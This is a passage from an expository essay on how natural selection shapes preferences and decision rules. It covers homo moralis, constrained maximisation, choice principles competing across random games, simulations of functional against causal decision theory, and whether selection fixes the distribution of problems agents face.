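But suppose that the partners are clones and that a lone defector earns 7. Clones who always cooperate earn 3 and clones who always defect earn 2, because neither kind ever meets the other, so cooperators do better. Adding the partner's full payoff to one's own wrongly suggests that selection will preserve a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Mutual cooperation then counts as 6, mutual defection as 4, and either role in a mixed pair as 8, so each act seems best against the other. Skyrms traces the error to multiplying relatedness by the partner's whole payoff, when the correct calculation uses only the difference that a partner's act makes.

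### The preferences that survive

Hamilton's shortcut describes an altruist, who values the partner's payoff as well as its own. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences selection would actually produce when types are hidden and matching is assortative. The answer is a different kind of unselfishness. They define *homo moralis* as an agent with the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

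where x is the agent's own strategy and y is the other's. The first term is the agent's material payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other agent did the same as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's principle of acting only on maxims one could will as universal law. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone acted alike.

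The degree of morality that survives is equal to σ. To see why, suppose that residents play x and a few newcomers play y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its fitness is

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

This equals the utility that a *homo moralis* with κ = σ gets from playing y against x. Residents of this type already play the strategy that maximises it, so a rare newcomer can at best equal their fitness. If a population behaves in any other way, some strategy gives newcomers higher fitness than the residents have, and a type committed to that strategy can invade.

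Under the formal theorem, *Homo moralis* with κ = σ does strictly better than newcomers who behave differently, provided it has only one best reply to its own equilibrium behaviour. As before, selection doesn't remove types that behave as the residents do. The proof that other types fail covers only those whose equilibrium behaviour is unique.

In the duopoly, two profit-maximisers earned 100 each. Two firms with a degree of morality κ would each produce 30/(3 + κ). If σ and κ are both one half, each produces about 8.6 and earns about 110. A rare profit-maximiser in this population meets its own type half the time. It produces about 10.3, earning 115 against a resident but only 97 against another profit-maximiser, for an average of 106. This is less than the residents' 110, so profit-maximisers die out even though they exploit the residents they meet. Visible preferences had the opposite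 effect in this game, because they led firms to overproduce.

In games like the duopoly, with smooth payoffs and diminishing returns, selfish preferences fail at any σ above zero. But in a game with two acts, a small σ may not change what anyone does. With Skyrms's payoffs, a *homo moralis* cooperates with a cooperator if κ is above one quarter and with a defector if κ is above two thirds, the same thresholds as before. Below one quarter it always defects, as a selfish agent does, so selection doesn't distinguish between them. If the other person's act doesn't affect one's payoff, every degree of morality survives.

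Alger and Weibull's own Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. The thresholds are again one quarter and two thirds, but between these thresholds agents cooperate with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 and is two thirds at κ = ½. Agents can gain by randomising because a cooperator and a defector together earn 9, more than the 8 a player earns from one mutual cooperation plus one mutual defection. In Skyrms's game the corresponding totals are 1 and 1.5, which favours doing what one's partner does.

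### Morality and altruism

In the dilemma with additive payoffs, altruism and morality lead to the same behaviour. An altruist cooperates if it puts a weight of more than one half on the other's payoff, and a *homo moralis* cooperates if κ is above one half. With Skyrms's payoffs, their behaviour can differ. Even an altruist who values the other's payoff as highly as its own defects against a defector, because mutual defection yields a total of 1.2 and a mixed pair only 1. A *homo moralis* with κ = 0.8 cooperates whatever its partner does. If σ is 0.8, a population of altruists could therefore remain in mutual defection, and rare cooperators could invade it.

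Morality in this sense can be less kind than selfishness. *Homo Moralis* (2012), a working paper by Alger and Weibull, includes an example suggested by Ariel Rubinstein. A visitor comes to a country where everyone plays the first of two strategies and earns less than 1. A selfish visitor would play the second strategy, which happens to give the local partner 2, the highest payoff in the game. A visitor with κ = 1 plays the second strategy only between a quarter and half of the time, depending on what the locals earn, because that mixture would work best if everyone used it. The partner therefore gets less on average than with a selfish visitor.

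### Where assortment comes from

Alger and Weibull's working paper derives σ for several ways of passing on preferences. If each child is equally likely to take after either parent, and parents pair at random, σ is one half between full siblings and one quarter between half-siblings. If each sibling copies a parent with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, σ between full siblings falls to ρ²/2. If business partners learned their values at school, σ is the proportion of partnerships that are between former schoolmates. In a society of small communities that each teach their own way of hunting, σ among hunting partners is the proportion of young men who stay where they grew up.

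With Skyrms's payoffs, full siblings would cooperate only if more than 60 per cent cooperated at the start, and half-siblings would end up defecting whatever the initial mix of cooperators and defectors. A rate of ρ = 0.7 would reduce σ between full siblings to just under one quarter, and cooperation would then fail between them too.

People take part in many interactions, and the level of assortment differs between them. Alger and Weibull conclude that selection would give each person a separate degree of morality for each interaction, so somebody might be highly moral in the family and nearly selfish in the market. These degrees of morality depend on whom people meet, not on the particular game's payoffs. The model takes the matching process as given and leaves out partner choice. If selfish agents could seek out moral ones, σ would depend on agents' preferences.

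### Does selection favour evidential reasoning?

Fitness has the form of evidential expected utility, but it doesn't follow that selection favours EDT agents. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above don't reason at all, since each inherits an act. The conditional probabilities are frequencies of pairs in the population, and no agent has to know them. Skyrms makes only the claim about fitness, and doesn't argue that organisms reason evidentially or that rational agents should.

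*Homo moralis* is a clear counterexample to the inference. Alger and Weibull's agents know how likely they are to meet each type, but each holds the others' strategies fixed while choosing its own, as a causal decision theorist would. They do what selection rewards because of what they value. A selfish EDT agent could do the same because of how it reasons. If it believes that its partner will copy its choice x with probability σ and will otherwise play y, it values x at

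σ · π(x, x) + (1 − σ) · π(x, y)

which is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) comes close to this in its definition of *homo moralis*, whose utility is the payoff it would expect if each other person switched to its strategy with probability κ. The switch is hypothetical, and the agent doesn't believe that it will happen. An agent that did believe it could cause the switch would behave in much the same way. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that moral concern of this kind has a similar mathematical effect to "magical thinking", the false belief that one's act influences what the opponent does.

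Selection for cooperation among relatives could therefore produce selfish EDT agents, moral CDT agents, CDT agents with a false belief, or agents that cooperate without thinking. They may all behave identically as long as σ stays the same. If σ changes, an EDT agent that knows the new value adjusts immediately, while an agent with a fixed κ of 0.8 keeps cooperating with strangers. Having a separate κ for each kind of interaction would remove much of this difference, but might take more resources to maintain than a single decision rule that works everywhere.

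An EDT agent in an assorted population can also choose an act that lowers its fitness. Fitness is an average over everyone of a given type, whereas an EDT agent conditions on its act and everything else it knows. Suppose that living on rich land adds 1 to fitness, and that half the land is rich. Rich land prompts 90 per cent of its residents to perform a ritual that lowers fitness by 0.1, and only 10 per cent of those on poor land perform it. An EDT agent that cannot tell which land it is on would treat performing the ritual as evidence of rich land, worth 0.8 in expected fitness, and so perform it. If all types are equally likely to live on rich land, a type that never performs the ritual is fitter than the EDT type by 0.1. The example has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and selection favours CDT in it.

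Knowledge about a partner can also leave a family of EDT agents worse off. Suppose an EDT agent has watched its siblings and knows that the one it is about to meet cooperates 90 per cent of the time. If its own choice gives it no further evidence about that sibling, cooperating is worth 0.81 to it and defecting 0.96, so it defects. When its siblings know as much and reason the same way, they defect too, and each earns 0.6 instead of the 0.9 from mutual cooperation. EDT agents lost the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem for the same reason. A *homo moralis* with κ above two thirds keeps cooperating whatever it has learned about its partner, and so would an FDT agent that regarded its siblings as running its own decision rule.

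Biologists have a second way of calculating fitness, called inclusive fitness, which looks causal. It adds up the effects of an agent's behaviour on itself and on others, weighting the effects on others by relatedness. The conditional average, sometimes called direct or neighbour-modulated fitness, instead adds up what an agent of a given type receives, including the help it gets because its neighbours tend to resemble it. In the additive dilemma, direct fitness counts a cooperator's extra chance R of receiving 6, while inclusive fitness counts the 6 it gives its partner, weighted by relatedness R. Both then subtract the 3 that the cooperator gives up, which leaves 6R − 3, so Skyrms treats them as different ways of computing the same value.

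Martens (2019), in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, accepts that direct and inclusive fitness are mathematically equivalent but denies that they describe the causes of altruism equally well. Martens argues that direct fitness is causally ambiguous, because a cooperator may do well through its own behaviour or only because its neighbours cooperate, whereas inclusive fitness separates these variables properly and parallels causal decision theory (CDT) in structure. A resemblance between formulas is not enough to show which decision rule selection favours, since the same facts about altruism would then support both EDT and CDT.

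The causal version applies to fewer cases. Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness*, finds that Hamilton's argument for the equivalence rests on two assumptions. The first is a weak form of additivity, without which neither measure is appropriate in its original form. The second is that actors control the social behaviour. If they don't, inclusive fitness fails even where neighbour-modulated fitness may still work. Okasha and Martens, in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, likewise note that Hamilton's original theory assumed additive payoffs. Skyrms's dilemma isn't additive, so a single cost and a single benefit can't describe it, but averaging over the actual pairs still gives the correct fitness. Jeffrey's formula is therefore the more general tool for counting offspring, but a biologist can use it whatever decision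 rule the organisms follow.

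## Competition between decision rules, and what it leaves undetermined

Most of the models so far varied acts or preferences but gave every agent the same way of reasoning. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two ways of reasoning. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements, even when it would gain more by breaking them, provided it believes the other party is also a constrained maximiser. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

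Gauthier was answering Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who accepts that it is rational to make agreements but sees no reason to keep one after the other side has done its part. In a series of dilemmas with a known last round, a constrained maximiser cooperates even in that round if it expects the other player to be constrained, whereas a straightforward maximiser defects because it has no future gains left to protect.

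### How reliable recognition must be

Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers can expect to do better if they make up a significant part of the population, can usually recognise each other, and seldom mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (7, 1, 10 and 4) show how good their recognition has to be. Let r be their share of the population, a the probability that a constrained maximiser recognises another one and so cooperates, and b the probability that it wrongly cooperates with a straightforward maximiser. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 6, so the averages are

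- constrained: 4 + 3ra − 3(1 − r)b
- straightforward: 4 + 6rb

These include meetings in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. Constrained maximisers do better when

a/b > (1 + r)/r

| Share of constrained maximisers | a/b must exceed | If a is 0.9, b must be below |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | 11 | 8 per cent |
| **50 per cent** | 3 | 30 per cent |
| **Nearly everyone** | 2 | 45 per cent |

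Rare constrained maximisers therefore need almost perfect recognition, because nearly everyone they meet might exploit them. Rare players with a conscience had the same difficulty in the trust game when signals were unreliable. If constrained maximisers take their own rarity into account, they stop cooperating and earn as much as everyone else. They may then survive, but they have no advantage that would make them spread.

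Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers. If two rational actors confront each other and each chooses a disposition, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The payoffs above show part of the difficulty, since being constrained is better against a constrained opponent whenever a is more than twice b, but loses 3b and gains nothing against a straightforward one. Each disposition can therefore be the best reply to itself, as in the Stag Hunt. This is a serious objection to Gauthier's claim that constraint is rational, but it matters less for selection, because agents that inherit their dispositions are rule-followers in Franssen's sense.

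### Choice principles in thousands of games

Gauthier's dispositions compete in one kind of problem, whereas Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, let eight choice principles compete in thousands of randomly drawn games. Each game was symmetric, with two acts and whole-number payoffs of up to 10. Every principle played every other in each game, and its average material payoff determined how fast it spread.

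A principle combined one of four ways of valuing an outcome with one of two ways of handling uncertainty. An agent could value

- its own payoff,
- the sum of both players' payoffs,
- its own payoff minus the other's, or
- low regret, where regret is how much less it got than the best reply to the opponent's act would have earned.

With half of the principles, a player treated the opponent's two acts as equally likely and chose the act with the highest expected value. With the rest, the player assigned no probabilities and chose the act whose worst result was least bad.

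In one version of the Stag Hunt, two agents who both hunt the stag earn 3 each, an agent who hunts hares earns 1, and an agent who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. A cautious agent that values its own payoff hunts hares, because its worst result is then 1 instead of 0. A cautious regret minimiser hunts the stag, because it misses out on 1 if it hunts the stag alone, but on 2 if it hunts hares while the other agent hunts the stag. Two regret minimisers therefore earn 3 each.

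When all agents were cautious, regret minimisers did best. They earned 6.63 on average against each other, while a cautious agent that valued its own payoff earned 6.46 against them. In a population of cautious agents that valued their own payoffs, those agents earned 6.47 and a rare regret minimiser earned 6.65. Agents that valued the sum or the difference of the payoffs also earned less than regret minimisers in a population of regret minimisers. Galeazzi and Franke prove that the cautious regret minimiser is the only stable type among these four when payoffs are drawn independently from the whole numbers between 0 and any maximum.

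Robson and Samuelson wrote in 2011 that studying hidden preferences through the indirect evolutionary approach leads to "no new results". The usual result is that selection on hidden preferences favours material self-interest, but this depends on the assumption that agents know how others behave. The agents here don't know this, and those that value only their material payoff and guard against the worst case lose the evolutionary competition.

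When all eight principles competed, three survived. With a small mutation rate, nearly every starting population ended up with about 28 per cent cautious regret minimisers, 38 per cent regret minimisers who assumed even odds, and 28 per cent payoff maximisers who assumed even odds. Galeazzi and Franke note that the last two always choose the same act, because the act that minimises expected regret also maximises expected payoff, whatever the probabilities.

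In these games, the cautious regret minimiser also makes the same choices as an agent that assumes even odds. Suppose act A is better by d if the opponent plays one way, and act B is better by e if the opponent plays the other way. An agent that assumes even odds chooses A if d is larger than e. A cautious regret minimiser risks a regret of e by choosing A and d by choosing B, so it also chooses A if d is larger. If one act is better in both cases, every agent chooses it. Galeazzi and Franke conclude from simulated averages of 6.636 and 6.634 that cautious regret minimisers can invade a population of the other two types, but random choices in ties could easily produce a gap that small.

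Selection therefore eliminated five principles but could not favor any of the other three over the rest. Their final shares probably reflect how mutation worked. The most common of the three is one mutation away from each of the other two, which differ from each other in both their values and their handling of uncertainty.

A preference for low regret has an advantage if the same agent sometimes has probabilities and sometimes doesn't. Galeazzi and Franke calculate that if agents lack a definite belief about the opponent just 1 per cent of the time, this is the only stable preference, although its advantage is small, about 0.002 per game.

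### FDT against CDT

All of Galeazzi and Franke's agents treat the opponent's act as independent of their own, so their contest can't compare causal with functional decision theory. Topper compares the two theories, beginning with the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The population has 10,000 agents, split equally among FDT agents, agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. The defectors represent CDT agents, which always defect in a single dilemma.

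Before acting, each agent reads its opponent's type with an accuracy of 0.9, and a wrong reading is equally likely to show either of the other two types. Agents meet random opponents 100 times per generation. Then 1 per cent of them reproduce, 1 per cent die and 0.1 per cent switch to a random type. Higher earnings make an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

An FDT agent knows how common each type is and how accurate the readings are. If it reads its opponent as FDT, it reasons that an FDT agent with the same reading would make the same choice, so it cooperates. If it reads the opponent as another type, it defects. The first-generation averages, with separate figures for each kind of opponent worked out from Topper's equations, are:

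| | Against FDT | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 6.7 | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.8 |
| **CDT** | 4.3 | 4 | 10 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperators** | 1.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.1 |

An FDT agent earns 0.15 less than a CDT agent against each of the other types, because of misreadings, but 2.4 more against FDT agents. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

When Topper's FDT agents identified an opponent's type with an accuracy of 0.6 or less, they always defected and did no better or worse than CDT agents. They began to gain ground at an accuracy of about 0.65. Cooperating lowers an FDT agent's payoff by 3 and its opponent's cooperation raises it by 6, so the agent cooperates only if there is more than an even chance that its opponent is an FDT agent that has also identified it correctly. Once the cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, this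 requires an accuracy above 0.64, which explains the change between 0.6 and 0.65.

FDT also did well in six runs with randomly drawn dilemma payoffs. It took over from a large initial majority of CDT agents, but only with mutation. Without mutation, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Mutation raises the share of whichever type is rarer, because more agents switch out of a common type than into it. In the run with mutation, this increased FDT's share until recognition became useful. Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents and that CDT can't do the reverse, but FDT's invasion depends on mutation steadily supplying new FDT agents.

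Topper's second environment is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $10,000 and $1,000 in the boxes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents average $9,910 and CDT agents $1,100. FDT spread so fast that a population that started with only CDT agents had the same mix after 200 generations as one that started evenly split.

Topper then drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy always above one half. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. If H is the high reward, L the low one and p the predictor's accuracy, leaving the low reward is worthwhile only if

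H/L > p/(2p − 1)

An FDT agent takes only one box if H is large enough relative to L. H need only be about 1 per cent larger than L when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, but must be more than 5.5 times as large when it is 55 per cent accurate. Otherwise the FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The agents interact only with the predictor, so the simulation mostly confirms what the expected payoffs already imply about a world where agents face only this problem.

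In the third environment, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to come close to two-thirds of the average guess. The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents that guess at random. An FDT agent takes into account that all other FDT agents will make the same guess. A CDT agent predicts the average from the random and FDT agents but leaves out the other CDT agents. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the expected average.

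The population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT, even when it started with 80 per cent CDT agents. CDT agents survived because both types guessed 0 once the random guessers were gone. Mutation occasionally brought random guessers back, and FDT regained a small advantage each time.

Topper admits that this version of CDT is "rather shallow". A causal reasoner can still predict what other causal reasoners will do. It only has to treat their guesses as unaffected by its own, and in a population of 10,000 a single guess hardly changes the average anyway. If the CDT agents had accurate beliefs about everyone, both types would guess 20 in the first round, and both would be right. FDT wins this contest because the CDT agents' beliefs are less accurate. Greene's test for decision theories counts only cases where the agent's beliefs are accurate, so it would exclude this contest.

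### Missing competitors

Topper left EDT out because of its known problems and unpopularity. In a LessWrong discussion of the simulations (the gears to ascension, 2023, *Found Paper*), the commenter jacob_cannell complained that Topper had compared FDT only with "the obviously inferior CDT". The complaint is fair for the dilemma, because EDT agents that recognised each other would probably cooperate too, as they do with near-copies. In the transparent-box problem, however, EDT agents take both boxes and would have lost along with the CDT agents.

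Another commenter, Heighn, replied with a case in which EDT does worse than both CDT and FDT. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Paying has no effect on the termites, and when there are none, agents disposed to pay lose $1,000 while agents disposed to refuse lose nothing.

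In reply, jacob_cannell argued that a homeowner who already has the letter does better by paying, and that an EDT agent could commit in advance to refusing. But selection depends on how all homeowners do, including those who received no letter because they would have refused to pay. Advance commitment helps only agents that foresee the problem and can bind themselves.

Topper also concludes that FDT can do better than CDT in the dilemma but never worse, because an FDT agent defects whenever cooperating would not benefit it. This conclusion depends on how Topper's agents calculate. An agent that has read its opponent as FDT considers only meetings in which it gets that reading. It ignores meetings in which it misreads an FDT opponent and defects, while the opponent reads it correctly and cooperates. The policy of cooperating on an FDT reading also produces the gain from those meetings, so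 an FDT agent that evaluated the whole policy would count it.

With equal numbers of each type and an accuracy of 0.6, FDT agents would cooperate, because doing so would raise their average payoff from 6 to 6.2. But FDT agents sometimes mistake CDT agents for fellow FDT agents, which would raise the CDT agents' average payoff from 6 to 6.4. FDT agents would therefore fall behind despite earning more than before. A rule that maximises its followers' own payoff can lose to one that benefits more from their mistakes.

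The simulations also leave out mimics, which were a serious problem for commitment preferences. FDT protects an agent from exploitation by types it can identify, but it doesn't make the agent harder to imitate. Suppose that an agent sends the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent but always defects. In a population almost entirely of FDT agents, it averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while they average 6.7. If FDT agents know how common mimics are, they stop cooperating once mimics make up four-ninths of the two groups combined, and from then on everyone earns 4.

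### A rule or a preference?

Every agent in Topper's dilemma wants only its own payoff, so only the decision rule can explain why some cooperate. Outside a simulation, we can't assume that agents care only about their own payoffs. If a CDT agent disliked defecting against agents it took to be its own kind, and that dislike outweighed a gain of 3 units, it would make the same choices as an FDT agent in the first generation and earn the same payoffs.

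In Parfit's hitchhiker, a CDT agent pays the driver on reaching town if it would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise. An FDT agent that wants only money also pays. The driver rescues both equally often and both lose the same $1,000, so selection doesn't favour either.

A 2010 debate on LessWrong was about this ambiguity. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that the rule is what changed. It defines a "Parfitian filter" as any situation that only minds with a certain disposition get through. In its main example, a perfect predictor called Omega rescues a dying hitchhiker only if it predicts that the hitchhiker will later pay one cent. Natural selection is a similar filter, because people exist only if their ancestors were disposed to make great sacrifices to care for their children.

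The post offers two explanations of why the survivor pays. The survivor may care about Omega's gain as well as its own, or it may care only about itself and have a decision rule that can survive the filter. The post calls these explanations "observationally equivalent" but prefers the second, because the first also assumes that the survivor values Omega's gain for its own sake. Both explanations already include the fact that the survivor passed the filter, so the second needs no extra assumption for it.

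On this account, a moral feeling is what it feels like to have such a rule. The post applies this to experiments reviewed by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which participants kept insisting that an act was wrong even after the experimenters had removed every bad consequence participants could point to. Greene saw this as poor reasoning. The post suggests that people evolved a tendency to act for the sake of benefits that their acts do not cause, long before they could explain this tendency.

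A commenter called Perplexed suggested that natural selection gave people a roughly standard decision theory and then adjusted their preferences. On this account, selection also made people dislike breaking promises and gave them body language that makes them bad at lying, so a driver can trust a hitchhiker's promise to pay. Parents care for their children because they value their children's welfare, which also requires no new decision theory.

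Each side thought its explanation was simpler. The post counts the things an agent values, while Perplexed counts departures from ordinary decision theory. Both explanations assume that agents survived a filter, but each also adds complexity, one by changing what the agent values and the other by changing its decision rule. The rule-based explanation must also specify the rule. When pressed, the post's author described only a class of theories that give equal weight to the benefits an act causes and those it doesn't.

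They were also discussing different cases. In the post's version, Omega and the hitchhiker never communicate, so there is no promise to keep and a dislike of breaking promises would not make anyone pay. Perplexed's explanation works only because it restores the promise. Most real bargains do involve promises, though, and nobody has met Omega, so we can't settle the matter by observing how people behave with such a predictor.

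Perplexed proposed measuring people's values through their choices. The post's author replied that choices alone don't identify values. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think the apple is easier to get. The agent's decision rule is a third unknown, alongside its values and beliefs.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees with Perplexed. Schwarz accepts that evolution may have favoured people who refuse to give in to blackmail or who cooperate in dilemmas, but points out that a change of preferences produces both behaviours. Someone proud enough to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer is a poor target, even if they reason causally. Schwarz would choose a CDT agent that cares about others to succeed in a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz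 thinks such situations practically never arise.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents have worse lives. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. They would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so FDT tells them to have children. A CDT agent stays childless and is happier. This is an objection to FDT if success means getting what one wants, but the FDT agent does better if success means leaving copies. The post explains parental care in a similar way, using the disposition that Schwarz finds absurd to explain why parents exist.

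Moral philosophers disagree in a similar way about social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) contrasts norms that constrain self-interested reasoning with norms that change the game. In its example, two soldiers in a Prisoner's Dilemma must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or run. A norm might stop them from reasoning their way to running. Or it might attach enough shame or punishment to desertion that staying becomes each soldier's best choice if the other stays. The encyclopedia reports growing agreement that social norms usually work by changing the game. Gauthier, by contrast, revised the standard account of rational choice.

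### Two cases that separate them

Two other problems would distinguish the promise-keeper from the FDT agent, assuming nobody else ever finds out what the agent did. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with no promises made. In the other, the agent promises $1,000 to a rescuer who cannot predict behaviour and helps anyone who makes the promise.

| | CDT agent that hates breaking promises | FDT agent that wants only money |
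|---|---|---|
| **Driver who detects lies** | Pays | Pays |
| **Dilemma with a copy, no promise** | Defects and gets 4 | Cooperates and gets 7 |
| **Promise to a rescuer who can't predict** | Pays $1,000 | Keeps $1,000 |

In the dilemma, the promise-keeper has made no promise and has no other reason to cooperate. When the rescuer doesn't predict, the FDT agent recognises that the rescue didn't depend on whether it would pay, so paying would gain it nothing. Selection favours the FDT agent in both cases, provided it needs few resources to tell copies and predictors from everyone else.

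These cases can rule out a particular preference, but not every preference. A CDT agent might hate breaking promises and also care about its copy, and would then cooperate in the dilemma. Skyrms's payoffs could distinguish this agent from an FDT agent, because under them two altruists can get stuck in mutual defection, while FDT copies cooperate. But a *homo moralis* with κ = 1 would also cooperate under those payoffs.

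More generally, if preferences can depend on every detail of a situation, then for any decision rule, some set of preferences would make a CDT agent choose exactly as that rule does. Those preferences might amount to a separate desire for each problem, whereas a rule also applies to problems that its followers and their ancestors never faced. An agent's behavior in unfamiliar problems is therefore better evidence about its rule than any number of choices in familiar ones.

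Cases in which an unpredicting rescuer leads the FDT agent and the promise-keeper to act differently may be rare. Suppose that the FDT agent values its life at $1,000,000 and isn't sure whether the rescuer can detect lies. If h is the probability that the rescuer can detect them with 99 per cent accuracy, being disposed to pay is better whenever h exceeds about 0.001. The FDT agent therefore keeps the money only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the rescuer couldn't have read its intentions. Among people who can usually see something of each other's intentions, it would almost always pay, as the promise-keeper does. Selection would then have few chances to favour one agent over the other, even in the very long run.

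## Whether selection supplies the distribution of problems

Which of two rules selection favours can depend on how often agents meet the few problems in which the rules differ, such as a rescuer who certainly can't predict them. The score V(d) depends on the same frequencies, which Greene's tests leave open. One could try to take the frequencies from the past, since any process that selects agents also confronts them with problems. Spelled out, the argument is:

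1. Ranking decision rules by average performance requires a problem distribution.
2. Selection exposed past agents to a particular distribution.
3. The rules that survived did better on that distribution than the rules that vanished.
4. Future agents will face the same distribution.
5. So the surviving rules are the best ones for future agents.

In a more modest version, we learn only the distribution of problems from selection, and the theorist works out the scores. This version does not need the premise about how well the survivors did.

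### Frequency and order

Unless one rule is best in every problem, ranking the rules requires weighting the problems. But knowing how often each problem occurs may not be enough to rank the rules. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, discusses an animal that has to survive a fixed number of days before it can breed, and that can't tell how many predators are about. In a numerical example invented here, predators are common on half of all days, and the animal must survive for ten days. A bold animal survives a day with probability 0.99 when predators are rare and 0.5 when they are common. For a cautious animal, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6.

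| Predator numbers | Bold animals that survive | Cautious animals that survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Change at random every day** | 5% | 8% |
| **Stay the same for all ten days** | 45% | 30% |

The ranking reverses even though dangerous days are equally common in both cases. If predators stay common for ten days, nearly every animal dies whatever it does, so only how it behaves when predators are rare matters.

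A defender of the argument can reply that the whole ten days are one problem. Fawcett and colleagues note that the axioms of rational choice concern one-off choices, which may include a single choice among rules for an entire lifetime. This reply preserves the premise, but there are far more possible lifetimes than possible days, so the frequencies of lifetimes are much harder to estimate.

The average can also be the wrong measure when conditions differ between generations. Suppose good and bad generations alternate, and the followers of one rule leave 3 offspring each in good generations and 0.3 in bad ones. They average 1.65, but their numbers fall by a tenth every two generations, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A rule whose followers always leave 1.2 offspring takes over despite its lower average. To match what selection does here, V(d) would have to measure long-run growth.

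### Readers and repayers

The premise that selection exposed agents to a particular distribution of problems is harder to defend when the problems involve other agents. Leimar and McNamara (2023) observe in *Game theory in biology* that, in social behaviour, a major part of an individual's environment is the decision-making machinery of its partners, which also evolves.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Help raises a receiver's payoff by 10 and lowers the helper's by 1. A receiver who gets help can then give 3 back to the helper or keep everything. Some helpers, called readers, give up 0.1 to find out which kind of receiver they face, and help only those who give back. The other helpers help everyone. Helpers and receivers each compete only within their own group. The table lists the receiver's payoff first.

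| | Helper reads | Helper doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver repays** | 7, 1.9 | 7, 2 |
| **Receiver keeps everything** | 0, −0.1 | 10, −1 |

Let x be the share of helpers who read and y the share of receivers who repay. Repayers always earn 7, while keepers earn 10(1 − x) on average, so repaying is better when more than 30 per cent of helpers read. Reading lowers a helper's payoff by 0.1 but saves it 1 whenever it meets a keeper, so reading is better when fewer than 90 per cent of receivers repay.

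If everyone repays, reading is a waste and readers decline. Once few helpers read, keepers do better than repayers and spread. Once there are many keepers, reading is worthwhile again. The only resting point with all four types present has 30 per cent readers and 90 per cent repayers. The replicator equation, applied to each population separately, gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.9 − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(10x − 3)

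Under these equations the quantity 3 ln x + 7 ln(1 − x) + 0.9 ln y + 0.1 ln(1 − y) never changes, so the shares circle the resting point forever without getting closer to it. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer describes the same circling in other games with this pattern of incentives. A population that starts with 50 per cent readers and 90 per cent repayers goes through these stages:

| Helpers who read | Receivers who repay | Repayers earn | Keepers earn |
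|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 90% | 7 | 5 |
| **30%** | 99.999% | 7 | 7 |
| **14%** | 90% | 7 | 8.6 |
| **30%** | 29% | 7 | 7 |

A receiver here faces one of two problems, a helper who reads or a helper who doesn't, and x is the probability that the helper reads. Someone who measured x accurately would rank repaying above keeping if they measured it at the first stage, and below keeping if they measured it at the third.

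*Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models a richer version of this game, in which a player can give up some payoff to watch a few of a partner's past decisions before deciding whether to trust. Partners vary continuously in how often they cooperate. When players can watch two or more decisions, the population sometimes settles into a stable mixture of wholly untrustworthy and fairly trustworthy partners, and sometimes cycles. Watching is worthwhile only while partners vary, and the mixture of watchers and trusting players maintains that variation. Trustworthiness collapses when players can't watch at all.

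### Ties between survivors

One reply is to average the distribution over a long period, which gives an exact answer in the example. Dividing the second equation by y(1 − y) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(y/(1 − y)). The logarithm returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the average of 10x − 3 over the cycle must be zero. The average share of readers is therefore 30 per cent, and repayers and keepers both earn 7 on average. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) proves that shares cycle and average out in this way in a class of two-by-two games that includes this one.

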